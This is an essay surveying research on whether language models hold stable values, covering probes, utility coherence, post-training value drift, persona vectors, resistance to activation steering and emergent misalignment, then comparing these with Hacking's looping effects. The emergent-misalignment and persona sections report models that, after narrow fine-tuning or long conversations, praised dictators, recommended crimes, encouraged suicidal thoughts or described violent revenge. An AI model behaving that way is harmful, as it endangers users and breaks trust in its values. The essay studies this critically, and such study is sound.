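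This pattern strengthens the earlier worry that labelling errors produced the circle Han and colleagues found in Qwen's activations. Chetvergov and colleagues did not test that labelling procedure, but they show that models often confuse neighbouring values, an error that could produce such a circle.

Sorting tasks make a model rank many values at once. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people and 12 models the same 140 moral statements. Participants placed eight statements in the highest column, twelve in the next, and so on down to eight in the lowest. The researchers found three typical outlooks in the human sorts and named them Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 240 sorts in total.

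Zheng and colleagues found that model families differed greatly in how closely their structure matched the human one. Models also differed in how much their rankings varied between repetitions, and a stable ranking was not necessarily human-like. Rewording the prompt also had a notable effect.

Their main measure of structure uses differences between individuals for people, but for a model it uses the main ways in which the model's ten repeated sorts differ from one another. A model that gave exactly the same sensible ranking every time would therefore have no structure to compare, and for a nearly consistent model the measure would mostly describe noise. When the rankings are identical, the researchers instead compare the model's average ranking with the three human outlooks, which seems a better measure for stable models generally.

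### Other languages and real conversations

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers across 25 languages without first choosing a short list of values. Their system, UniVaR, turns a question and its answer into a list of numbers. They translated everything into English, then trained UniVaR to give similar numbers to answers that came from the same model in the same original language. One training question was whether the model would rather work overtime or delegate to protect its work-life balance. In the paper's illustration, Llama 2 answers in English that it would delegate, while ChatGLM answers in Chinese that finishing the work is its responsibility.

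UniVaR identified the model and language behind an answer about 20% of the time, out of 127 possible combinations, compared with 4% for the best general-purpose text embedding and 0.8% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to about 2.6% on questions unrelated to values, which suggests that it does not rely only on general writing style. But UniVaR was trained only on value questions, so some drop was likely anyway.

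Cahyawijaya and colleagues map these numbers to show how similar different cultures' values are. But their method assumes that each model has distinct values in each language, and it rewards anything that helps distinguish one combination of model and language from another, which could include translation errors or different refusal habits. These results are compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that value vectors from English answers also work in other languages, since a model can share a concept across languages but rank it differently in each.

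Researchers also learn little from questionnaires about what people actually ask models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the values Claude, Anthropic's model, expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, and found 3,307 different values. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the topic. For example, Claude stressed healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. An adviser with fixed values would also talk about different ones in these situations, so such differences don't show that Claude's values are unstable. To test stability, a researcher would need conversations that raise the same issue in different ways.

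### Coherent preferences

One can also test whether a model's different choices are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome, much as Gilg and colleagues later did for tasks. They found that larger models' choices fitted these utilities better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

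A utility model predicts choices between pairs of options the researcher hasn't tested. In the simple version used for Gemma's tasks, a language model that chooses A over B 84% of the time gives A a utility about 1 higher than B. If it also chooses B over C 84% of the time, A's utility should be about 2 higher than C's, and the language model should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities would fit all three results.

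Researchers usually present each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the choices. This removes much of the position bias from the results, but it also hides how biased the model was. A model that always chose the first option would seem indifferent between all outcomes, and its averaged choices would fit equal utilities perfectly. Coherence is therefore weak evidence of stable values unless the model also shows clear preferences.

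The choice of outcomes to compare also matters. A model could correctly rank losing a pen, a phone and a home, and also rank a white lie, a broken promise and perjury, without any consistent view on whether losing a home is worse than perjury. High accuracy within each series would show that the model understands degrees of loss and dishonesty, but consistent comparisons between the series would be better evidence of stable priorities among values.

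### Three explanations of an unstable answer

Suppose a model advises the sister in the warehouse story to stay silent in one prompt and to tell the manager in another. The model's internal representation of its preferences may have changed between prompts. Or its preference may be stable, but the answer format or the researcher's scoring distorts the measurement. The model may also be following a stable rule and giving different advice because the situations differ. For example, it might recommend silence if the brother stole medicine for a sick child, but disclosure if he stole to pay for gambling.

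A researcher can distinguish these by changing only the form of the question in one test and a morally relevant fact in another. A probe can then show whether the model's internal preference changes along with its answer.

| Explanation | After a change in form | After a change in a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable representation | The probe's reading and the answer both change | Neither changes in a consistent way |
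| Stable representation, poor readout | The answer changes but the probe's reading doesn't | The probe's reading changes consistently, but the answer may not |
| Stable rule that depends on context | Neither changes | Both change in the same way each time |

To test whether a model's values are stable, a probe has to measure preference and not just topic. Gilg and colleagues' probe is suitable because it scores each task on its own, so the order of two options can't affect the score. A researcher could use it to estimate the utility of each option, then offer the model the pair in both orders. If the model's choices depend on the order but their averages over both orders follow the utilities across many pairs, the order effect arises when the model turns utilities into choices.

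In these models, each token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the options come after the question, changing their order leaves the question's activations identical, so any difference in the answer must arise while the model processes the options or chooses between them. Llama-3-8B's tendency to choose the second option is most plausibly a readout problem. Rewording the question changes the activations from the start, so either of the first two explanations in the table could account for Mistral's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Du and colleagues did not record activations, so we can't tell from their results which one is right.

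The context effects that Zhang and colleagues measured are partly predictable, so they look more like a rule, though not necessarily a good one. Most people would accept that an assistant should give more weight to security when a community is in danger. It is less obvious that it should give more or less weight to power because the prompt mentions someone of higher rank. An experiment can show that a model responds consistently to rank, but the researcher still has to decide whether rank should matter.

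## What keeps value representations in place

To find the mechanism that Boyd's account of kinds requires, researchers have to disturb a model's representation and observe what happens to it. They can train the model further, add a vector to its activations, or put it in an unusual conversation. Consistent answers from a model with fixed weights are not evidence of this mechanism.

### Persistence, robustness and correction

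Suppose a probe measures how strongly a model favours fairness, and d is the distance between the current reading and the usual one. A push of size p displaces the reading by rp, where r is the model's sensitivity. At each later step, which could be a token or a round of training, the displacement shrinks by a fraction k:

d₀ = rp, and dₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)dₜ

| | r | k | Displacement right after a push of 10 | Displacement five steps later |
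|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive persistence | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Robustness | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Active correction | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 |

Under passive persistence, the reading stays the same only as long as nothing pushes it. Under robustness, each push moves the reading only a little, but the effect doesn't wear off, so a hundred such pushes in the same direction would move it a hundred times as far as one. Under active correction, the reading moves and then returns, and only this is homeostasis in the strict sense.

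A researcher who measured the reading only once, after five steps, could easily mistake correction for robustness, so the experiment has to track the reading over time. It also must not intervene on the reading again after the push, because a return caused by a second intervention would not be evidence of correction.

### Structure that each training run rebuilds

Every new model starts from random weights, so if its value concepts resemble those of earlier models, the resemblance must come from the data, the architecture or the training method. If it comes from regularities in human text, base models should already have these concepts, models from different companies should share them, and training on different text should produce different ones.

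There is some evidence for the first two predictions. The moral directions in OLMo-2 1B took shape early in pretraining, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found something similar for characters. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, averaged the activations over each role's answers, and identified the main dimensions along which these averages differed. In Gemma 2 27B, these dimensions were nearly identical in the base and instruction-trained versions. But the base model was given answers that the instruction-trained model had written, so this shows that it represents the characters similarly but doesn't show that it would play them similarly.

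The first dimension ordered the roles almost identically in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with correlations above 0.92. The third dimension correlated at only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either. Training therefore seems to reproduce the broadest distinction reliably and the finer ones much less reliably. Training models on writing from separate communities would test whether different text produces a different structure.

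This mechanism explains why new models have similar value concepts, but it does not restore those concepts in a model after someone has altered them.

### Redundancy

If many layers and neurons carry the same information about a value, deleting one of them should do little damage. Suppose five layers each contribute 2 to a loyalty score of 10. If deleting one layer lowers the score only to 8, the representation is robust. If a later layer also raises its contribution from 2 to 4 in response, the score returns to 10, and the network has actively corrected the damage within a single pass.

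When researchers disable one layer of a network, later layers can compensate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work on this "hydra effect", but that work did not concern values. The closest evidence for values comes from Gilg and colleagues, who found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked a model's preferences. The information was available in several places, but this doesn't show that the model would use one if it lost another.

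### The pull of pretraining

Developers use far less data in post-training than in pretraining, and a little further fine-tuning can undo much of its effect. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to "elasticity", a tendency to return to the distribution that the model learned in pretraining. Since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, they model training as the joint compression of several datasets. When new data disturb the model, the change for each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

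|D₁| ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| ΔKL₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and ΔKL is how much further the model moves from that dataset's distribution. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the post-training dataset, the disturbance moves the model 10,000 times as far from the post-training distribution as from the pretraining distribution. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

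The theorem applies to a model that learns all the datasets at once. Developers usually train in stages, so fine-tuning doesn't include the pretraining text unless they mix some of it in. Without that, pretraining can help keep value representations in place only through its lasting effects on the weights, which the theorem doesn't describe.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, for example, the loss was 0.159, compared with 0.202 for the reverse. They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. But loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may have been easier to predict.

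In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first but lower after the reversal. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models arriving near their pretrained state. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples. It argues that examples are most likely to trigger a reversion when their targets differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

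These models returned to their earlier behavior only when researchers trained them on the opposite of what they had just learned, so the result isn't active correction. A better test would be to continue training on harmless text and check whether the model still drifts back. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in one class of models. That is compatible with both a pull towards pretraining and ordinary forgetting, which has no preferred direction.

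Even if the pull is real, it would protect only what pretraining produced. It could help preserve a model's concept of fairness while undoing the developer's efforts to make the model act fairly.

### When post-training sets a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the values models expressed throughout post-training. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these probabilities over each topic to get one number each for support, opposition and neutrality. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

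The drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training. If average support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. The drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the number comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. When a number hardly moves, its drift time means little.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama's answers by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training, while Alpaca raised the supportive share by 0.15. The models picked up these tendencies from their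 data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, often because GPT-3.5 had declined to take a position, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators intended to teach a view on immigration.

The second stage was preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The researchers compared three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model and then rewards the language model for high-scoring answers. DPO directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from the first stage as a reference. SimPO works similarly but without a reference model, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer leads by a set margin.

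Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no value drift" on two common preference datasets, but some changes were larger than that suggests. With one dataset, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than Alpaca had raised it in the first stage.

They suspected that the models changed little because the chosen and rejected answers in the data usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer either the supportive or the opposing answers. The table shows how much the preferred stance increased in the smaller Llama after WildChat training.

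| Method | Immigration, preferring support | Immigration, preferring opposition | Abortion, preferring support | Abortion, preferring opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference optimisation can therefore change expressed values a great deal when the data contain a clear contrast. This suggests that the values survived training on ordinary data mostly because little in those data pushed against them.

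The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards and only partly reverses one it doesn't, but on abortion DPO raised opposition by 0.90. They also conclude that PPO largely preserves earlier values, but in models trained on Alpaca it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54, more than DPO did. (The paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen here, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which model they describe.) DPO's learning rate was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of its larger effect in the table.

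PPO does include a corrective force. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ model after supervised fine-tuning)

The further the model moves, the larger the penalty, so training pulls the model back. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that a larger penalty weight, β, leads to less drift. This correction is active, but it comes from the developer's objective and stops when training ends.

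### The assistant as a bundle of traits

An assistant's traits may stabilize one another. Researchers study such traits with persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as difference-in-means vectors for character traits. An automated procedure can extract a trait's vector from just a description of the trait, and developers can then monitor the trait, suppress it or combine it with others.

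Lu and colleagues found that many traits vary together. The first dimension of their role activations ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. This result might have depended on the mix of roles, but when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first dimension again separated traits we would expect of an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, from flippant, mercurial and bitter.

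If the traits held one another in place, an assistant that became a little less calm should tend to recover. Lu and colleagues measured models' positions along this axis, which they define as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles. Coding and how-to questions kept models near the assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted further over successive turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

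Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour with activation capping, which moves an activation back whenever its position on the axis leaves the normal range. Because capping is a correction added from outside the model, its success suggests that the models' own corrective tendencies, if they have any, were too weak in these conversations. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona.

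### Recovery in the middle of a response

McKenzie and colleagues found the clearest case of a model counteracting interference with its activations. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token. In one example, the feature concerned body positions, and Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation, even though the direction was still being added.

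Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%, while the smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that gradually returned to the subject without announcing it.

The model may have noticed that its own text was off-topic. To test this, the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. The unsteered copy restarted more often than the steered model, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the steered model need not detect the change in its activations. Its restarts can still count as active correction, with the text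 providing the feedback.

On-topic text alone does not fully explain why a steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers steered the model and scored how relevant its continuations were. The average score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may be a more useful passage to continue from, or making it may activate something that resists the steering. Disabling 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling random features did not lower it.

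The experiments used irrelevant topics, and McKenzie and colleagues leave open what happens when steering affects honesty or harmful content. Models might have more difficulty recovering from steering that changes their values, because the effects can be harder to spot. A paragraph about body positions is obviously a mistake in an answer about probability. But if steering makes a model advise the sister in the warehouse to protect her brother, the advice is still a sensible reply to her question, so little in the text would prompt the model to restart. A model that did resist such steering would also resist a developer's attempts to make it more honest.

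### Emergent misalignment

Further training can change much more than a developer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this happened in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

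Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model trained on insecure code counted as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion with both random seeds. Three others met it with one seed, and seven with neither. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), but the claim that consistent misalignment requires more than 200 billion parameters rests on only two open models.

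The low rate may be due more to the use of insecure code as training data than to the models themselves. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work on Qwen3-32B that found no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families, sizes and training methods.

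The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of its task. By stopping early, Schreiber and Goldstein kept an average of 93% of the new coding skill without significant misalignment. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 out of about 40, so a developer would have to test for it each time. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (r = −0.60), which resembles the rebound that Ji and colleagues describe. This correlation could arise partly because a model with a low score has less room to fall.

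Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. They reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Controlling for response length removed most of the models' apparently quick realignment, which might otherwise suggest that something was pulling them back to their earlier values.

### The directions involved

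In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated domains, including code and sports.

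Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on a narrow harmful behaviour. The rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser at all.

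The results come from a single model, and they include an exception. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on code, the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%). This reverses the contrast that originally defined the phenomenon.

Removing the directions after fine-tuning was much less effective. Removing them while the model generated text cut misalignment by only about a third. When Nadaf edited the weights instead, about 97% of the structure was still in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. The edit seems to have targeted the wrong directions, since Nadaf explains that the edited weight directions had little to do with the misalignment. Nadaf describes the structure as having "re-formed", but the test involved no further training, so this does not appear to be self-repair.

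A study that Nadaf cites comes closer to showing active correction. When researchers steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing the weights the other way. If so, the harmful training objective counteracted the steering and kept the bad persona in place.

Other findings point to a shared structure that predates the fine-tuning. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice changed in nearly the same direction. Their similarity on Nadaf's index was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. However, Rao and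 colleagues found that previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently track behaviour during training.

### Whether the concepts changed

A misaligned model might have lost its concept of honesty, or it might have kept the concept but stopped favouring honest answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers the most direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered it with an honesty vector extracted before the fine-tuning. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the steering method, which is above its original score.

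The result shows that the old vector still works, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Even if the direction had rotated by 60 degrees, half of the old vector's length would still lie along the new direction (cos 60° = 0.5), and stronger steering could make up the difference. To measure the rotation, the researchers would need to extract the vector again from the misaligned model and compare it with the old one.

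Even so, much of the concept probably survived. Steering towards honesty also left about 21% to 24% of answers misaligned, so dishonesty was only part of what had changed. An example from Schreiber and Goldstein is consistent with this. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 were asked to complete "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Both completions treat betrayal as a serious wrong, but they differ in how to respond to it.

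Representations of preference may be less durable. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict Qwen's preferences, but it failed on a version of Qwen they had trained to be sadistic. Together, these results suggest that harmful fine-tuning mainly changes which values a model expresses, and perhaps how it represents its own preferences. But the results come from different models and methods, so a study that measured both kinds of representation in one model would be much more convincing.

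### Traits that move together

Training a model on bad financial advice can also make it dishonest and violent, which is evidence that these traits form a cluster. The training data contained no violence, so the link between the traits supports a new prediction, as a good natural kind should. The cluster has what Slater calls cliquish stability, meaning that if we find some of the traits, we can expect the others.

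The same link makes the cluster fragile. In OLMo-2 1B, the directions for care and fairness have a cosine of 0.26, so pushing an activation by 1 along the care direction also changes its fairness reading by about 0.26, even if the push was meant to affect only care. If the directions were at right angles, the fairness reading wouldn't change and harm to one value would be less likely to spread, but there would be less reason to call the values a cluster.

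If a homeostatic mechanism linked the traits, the others would help bring one back when it moved. In emergent misalignment, the others follow it instead, so the traits can stay together while the whole group moves.

The traits may not form a single group. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that different fine-tunes can produce different kinds of misalignment, which a single overall rate conceals. If one kind of training mainly produces deception and another mainly produces violence, researchers will have to find out which traits change together before they can explain why.

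## Human kinds and where the comparison fails

People's traits can also change together, sometimes because someone has put those people in a category. Ian Hacking studied such cases for decades. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, he argues that the human sciences, including psychiatry and much of social science, study "moving targets". Researchers classify people, the people change as a result, and the researchers have to revise the classification. He calls this the looping effect.

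### How a diagnosis changed its patients

Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality in unhappy patients. At first, a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade, the average was 17. Therapists had learned to expect many "alters" and encouraged patients to reveal more, so a large number became one of the standard symptoms. Psychiatrists also settled on a cause, childhood sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, and patients began to recover such memories. In 1983, Hacking said confidently that there would never be bars for people with multiple personalities as there were for gay people, but he visited one in 1991.

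*Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) lists five things that interact in such a loop: the classification, the people in it, the experts, institutions such as clinics and talk shows, and what experts and the public believe they know. These beliefs influence people even if they are false. Experts who reject a classification also affect the people it describes. When a patient told one Ontario doctor that she had multiple personality, the doctor asked for her health insurance card and said that the person named on it was the only one receiving treatment. Hacking thinks that if this convinced her, she would probably become a very different kind of person than if she had been treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

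Hacking claims only that being a multiple was not "a way to be a person" in 1955 and was one by 1985. He sets aside whether the disorder was real. Nobody in 1955 understood themselves, or dealt with friends and employers, as a multiple. He makes the same claim about high-functioning autism before 1950, although he thinks autism has neurobiological causes and existed long before it had a name. Looping can therefore affect a kind that also has a biological basis.

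Values could loop in the same way. Suppose Dana takes an online test based on Moral Foundations Theory and learns that she is a "loyalty person". She joins a forum for people with the same result, starts to notice disloyalty more often, and scores higher on loyalty the next time she takes the test. If enough people do this, loyalty will correlate with things it didn't before, and psychologists will have to change their description of loyal people.

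By 2007, Hacking had rejected his term "human kind" as "totally confused" because he no longer believed in a well-defined class of natural kinds to contrast it with. He gave up his later term "interactive kind" for similar reasons, but he still believed that classifications and the people they classify interact. Here, "human kind" means only a classification of people or their traits that can change the people it classifies.

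### Dogs, marijuana and stable loops

Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, divides the loop into two arcs. In the first, we act on a classification and the things we classified change. In the second, we revise the classification because of those changes. Neither arc requires the things classified to be human. People picked out the tamer wolves, treated them accordingly and bred them, which produced a new animal and eventually new categories such as "golden retriever". Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, describes a similar loop for marijuana. After the law classified it as a dangerous drug, growers hid their plants and bred much stronger strains. Botanists now disagree about whether there is one species or several.

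Hacking had replied to such examples that microbes don't know what we are doing to them, and that feedback changes animals over many generations, not within one lifetime. Khalidi answers that Hacking's own cases don't always require people to know how others classify them. Hacking allows, for instance, that women refugees who speak no English may acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because others treat them that way. Dogs also change within a lifetime when people train them, and Khalidi sees no reason why slower changes should matter less. I find no good reply to this in Hacking's texts. Khalidi's argument makes language models a possible case of looping, since they change mainly from one version to the next.

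People do react to labels in more ways than dogs react to breed names, because people can understand a label, argue with it and organise against it. Doctors treated homosexuality as a medical condition from the late nineteenth century, but gay pride and the movements before it gave gay people control over how others classified them.

Tsou mainly objects that feedback does not imply instability. Someone who learns that she has HIV will feel and act differently, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV. Looping occurs only if many people in a category change in roughly the same way, so that the old description no longer fits. Tsou thinks this is uncommon when a category corresponds to a biological kind. Depression is a mixed case. Its core symptoms, such as sadness and lack of energy, appear across cultures, but people in Western countries more often express it as guilt and people in China more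 often as headaches or dizziness. Tsou suggests that looping can create and stabilise these local forms without changing the core symptoms.

Khalidi credits Ron Mallon with the related point that looping sometimes stabilises a kind. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, treats stabilising feedback as a problem for accounts that use instability to explain what is special about human kinds, and emphasises how hard it is to predict whether they will change or stay the same.

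A simple example shows why the same loop can have either effect. Suppose patients conform completely to the experts' current description of them. If the description never changes, patients who depart from it come back, and the label holds the group together. But if each new description exaggerates the previous group of patients by 20%, an average of 2.5 personalities will reach about 15 after ten rounds:

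2.5 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 15.5

### From people to models

The comparison between human values and a model's representations can now be stated as an argument:

1. In people, the properties of a value type occur together because bodily and social mechanisms keep them together.
2. Language models group these properties in a similar way.
3. Therefore, the models' grouping will hold together and support predictions in the same way.

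The first premise is plausible, but survey data don't prove it. The three human requirements from which Schwartz derives his values suggest possible mechanisms. The correlations in his surveys show that certain priorities occur together, but not why. A stabilising loop could be one of the causes, if people who think of themselves as loyal try to live up to the description. Someone who agrees with Slater could drop the mechanisms from the premise and keep only the stability. But then the argument would lose its explanation of why the human grouping is stable, and with it the reason to expect the same of models.

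The second premise is only loosely true. Models place loyalty close to authority, much as Landy and Bartels' participants did. But the circle of Schwartz values in Qwen may result from how the answers were labelled, and the human circle concerns people's priorities rather than one network's concepts.

Even if the match were close, the network might not have learned the human concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes that part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the network processes examples of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. Probes provide evidence for the first condition and steering for the second, so some value directions roughly meet both.

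Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. One image network used the snow in the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. A network may also learn what the philosopher Florian Boge calls a functional concept proxy, which functions as a concept in some contexts but doesn't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. For example, a loyalty direction might work on stories about families and soldiers but fail on one about a lawyer who protects a client she despises. Freiesleben mainly discusses networks trained on labelled data, so his conclusion applies to language models only indirectly. He also finds little evidence that single units store concepts, but this doesn't count against value directions, which usually involve many entries of an activation.

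The inference fails even if we accept both premises. In a large collection of mallard photographs, webbed feet and flat bills appear together in nearly every picture, so someone who has seen half of the collection can predict a great deal about the rest. Gene exchange helps keep these features together in the ducks, but no such process operates in the photographs, and nothing would restore the feet if someone erased them from one picture.

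A language model may likewise have copied from text how the traits of loyal people occur together. This would support predictions about new texts of the same kind, but it gives us no reason to expect the traits to stay together if a developer trains the model on something else. They might stay together, since emergent misalignment shows that training on one bad behaviour can change many others. However, that is evidence about networks, and we would need it no matter how much we knew about people.

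### Rest without tiredness

The ten values in *BACH-V* include rest and satiety (having eaten enough). These two are a good test of whether a network has copied a value without the need behind it, because the human mechanisms are bodily and familiar. A person who decides that sleep is a waste of time will soon change her mind when she gets tired, but this can't happen to Llama because it never gets tired.

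Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found these two values with the same methods as the others, and at similar depths. In all six models, the layer they chose for steering towards satiety was within the range they used for the eight less bodily values, which include patriotism and integrity. For rest, it was at most one layer outside that range. Steering also worked for rest, as in the example of the exhausted hiker. Their methods therefore can't distinguish a value with a bodily need behind it from a description of such a value.

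A model's concept of a value can be sound even if the model lacks the need behind it, just as a doctor can understand gout without having had it. The model can learn from what people write that an exhausted hiker should stop. Its picture of Dana's values doesn't require the need either, because the mechanisms that keep those values in place are in Dana, and the picture should change when she does. The missing need matters most for expressed values, where the comparison would lead us to expect the model itself to behave like a person who has the value.

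The comparison with humans would lead to some wrong predictions. A person's desire for rest grows with the hours they have been awake, even if nobody mentions it. A model's reading for rest should rise only when something in the text gives it a reason to, such as a complaint about sore legs. If further training made the model stop recommending rest, fatigue would not restore the habit. A researcher could test whether length alone changes the reading by comparing long and short conversations on the same neutral subject. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because people who write long messages also tend to mention being tired.

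The objection is weaker for values such as tradition and patriotism. People maintain these partly through speeches, stories and arguments, which appear in training text. A model trained on such text might copy more of what sustains these values, though it would still lack the friends and neighbours who reward or punish people for living by them.

### What belongs to the kind

The members of a human kind are people. For language models, it is unclear whether the members are sets of weights, personas or single conversations, and the answer affects every claim about stability.

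A model's weights don't change between training runs, even if many journalists label it deceptive. But if a user tells the model during a conversation that it is fiercely loyal, its activations change at once, and its answers may change too. Unless the system saves the conversation or a developer trains on it, the effect ends with the conversation. A persona, such as the default assistant or Damien Kross, the cruel character that Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play, can recur in many conversations and even in different models. It can change when someone rewrites a prompt or trains a new model on text about it.

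| Possible member | When a label can change it | Whether its values hold together |
|---|---|---|
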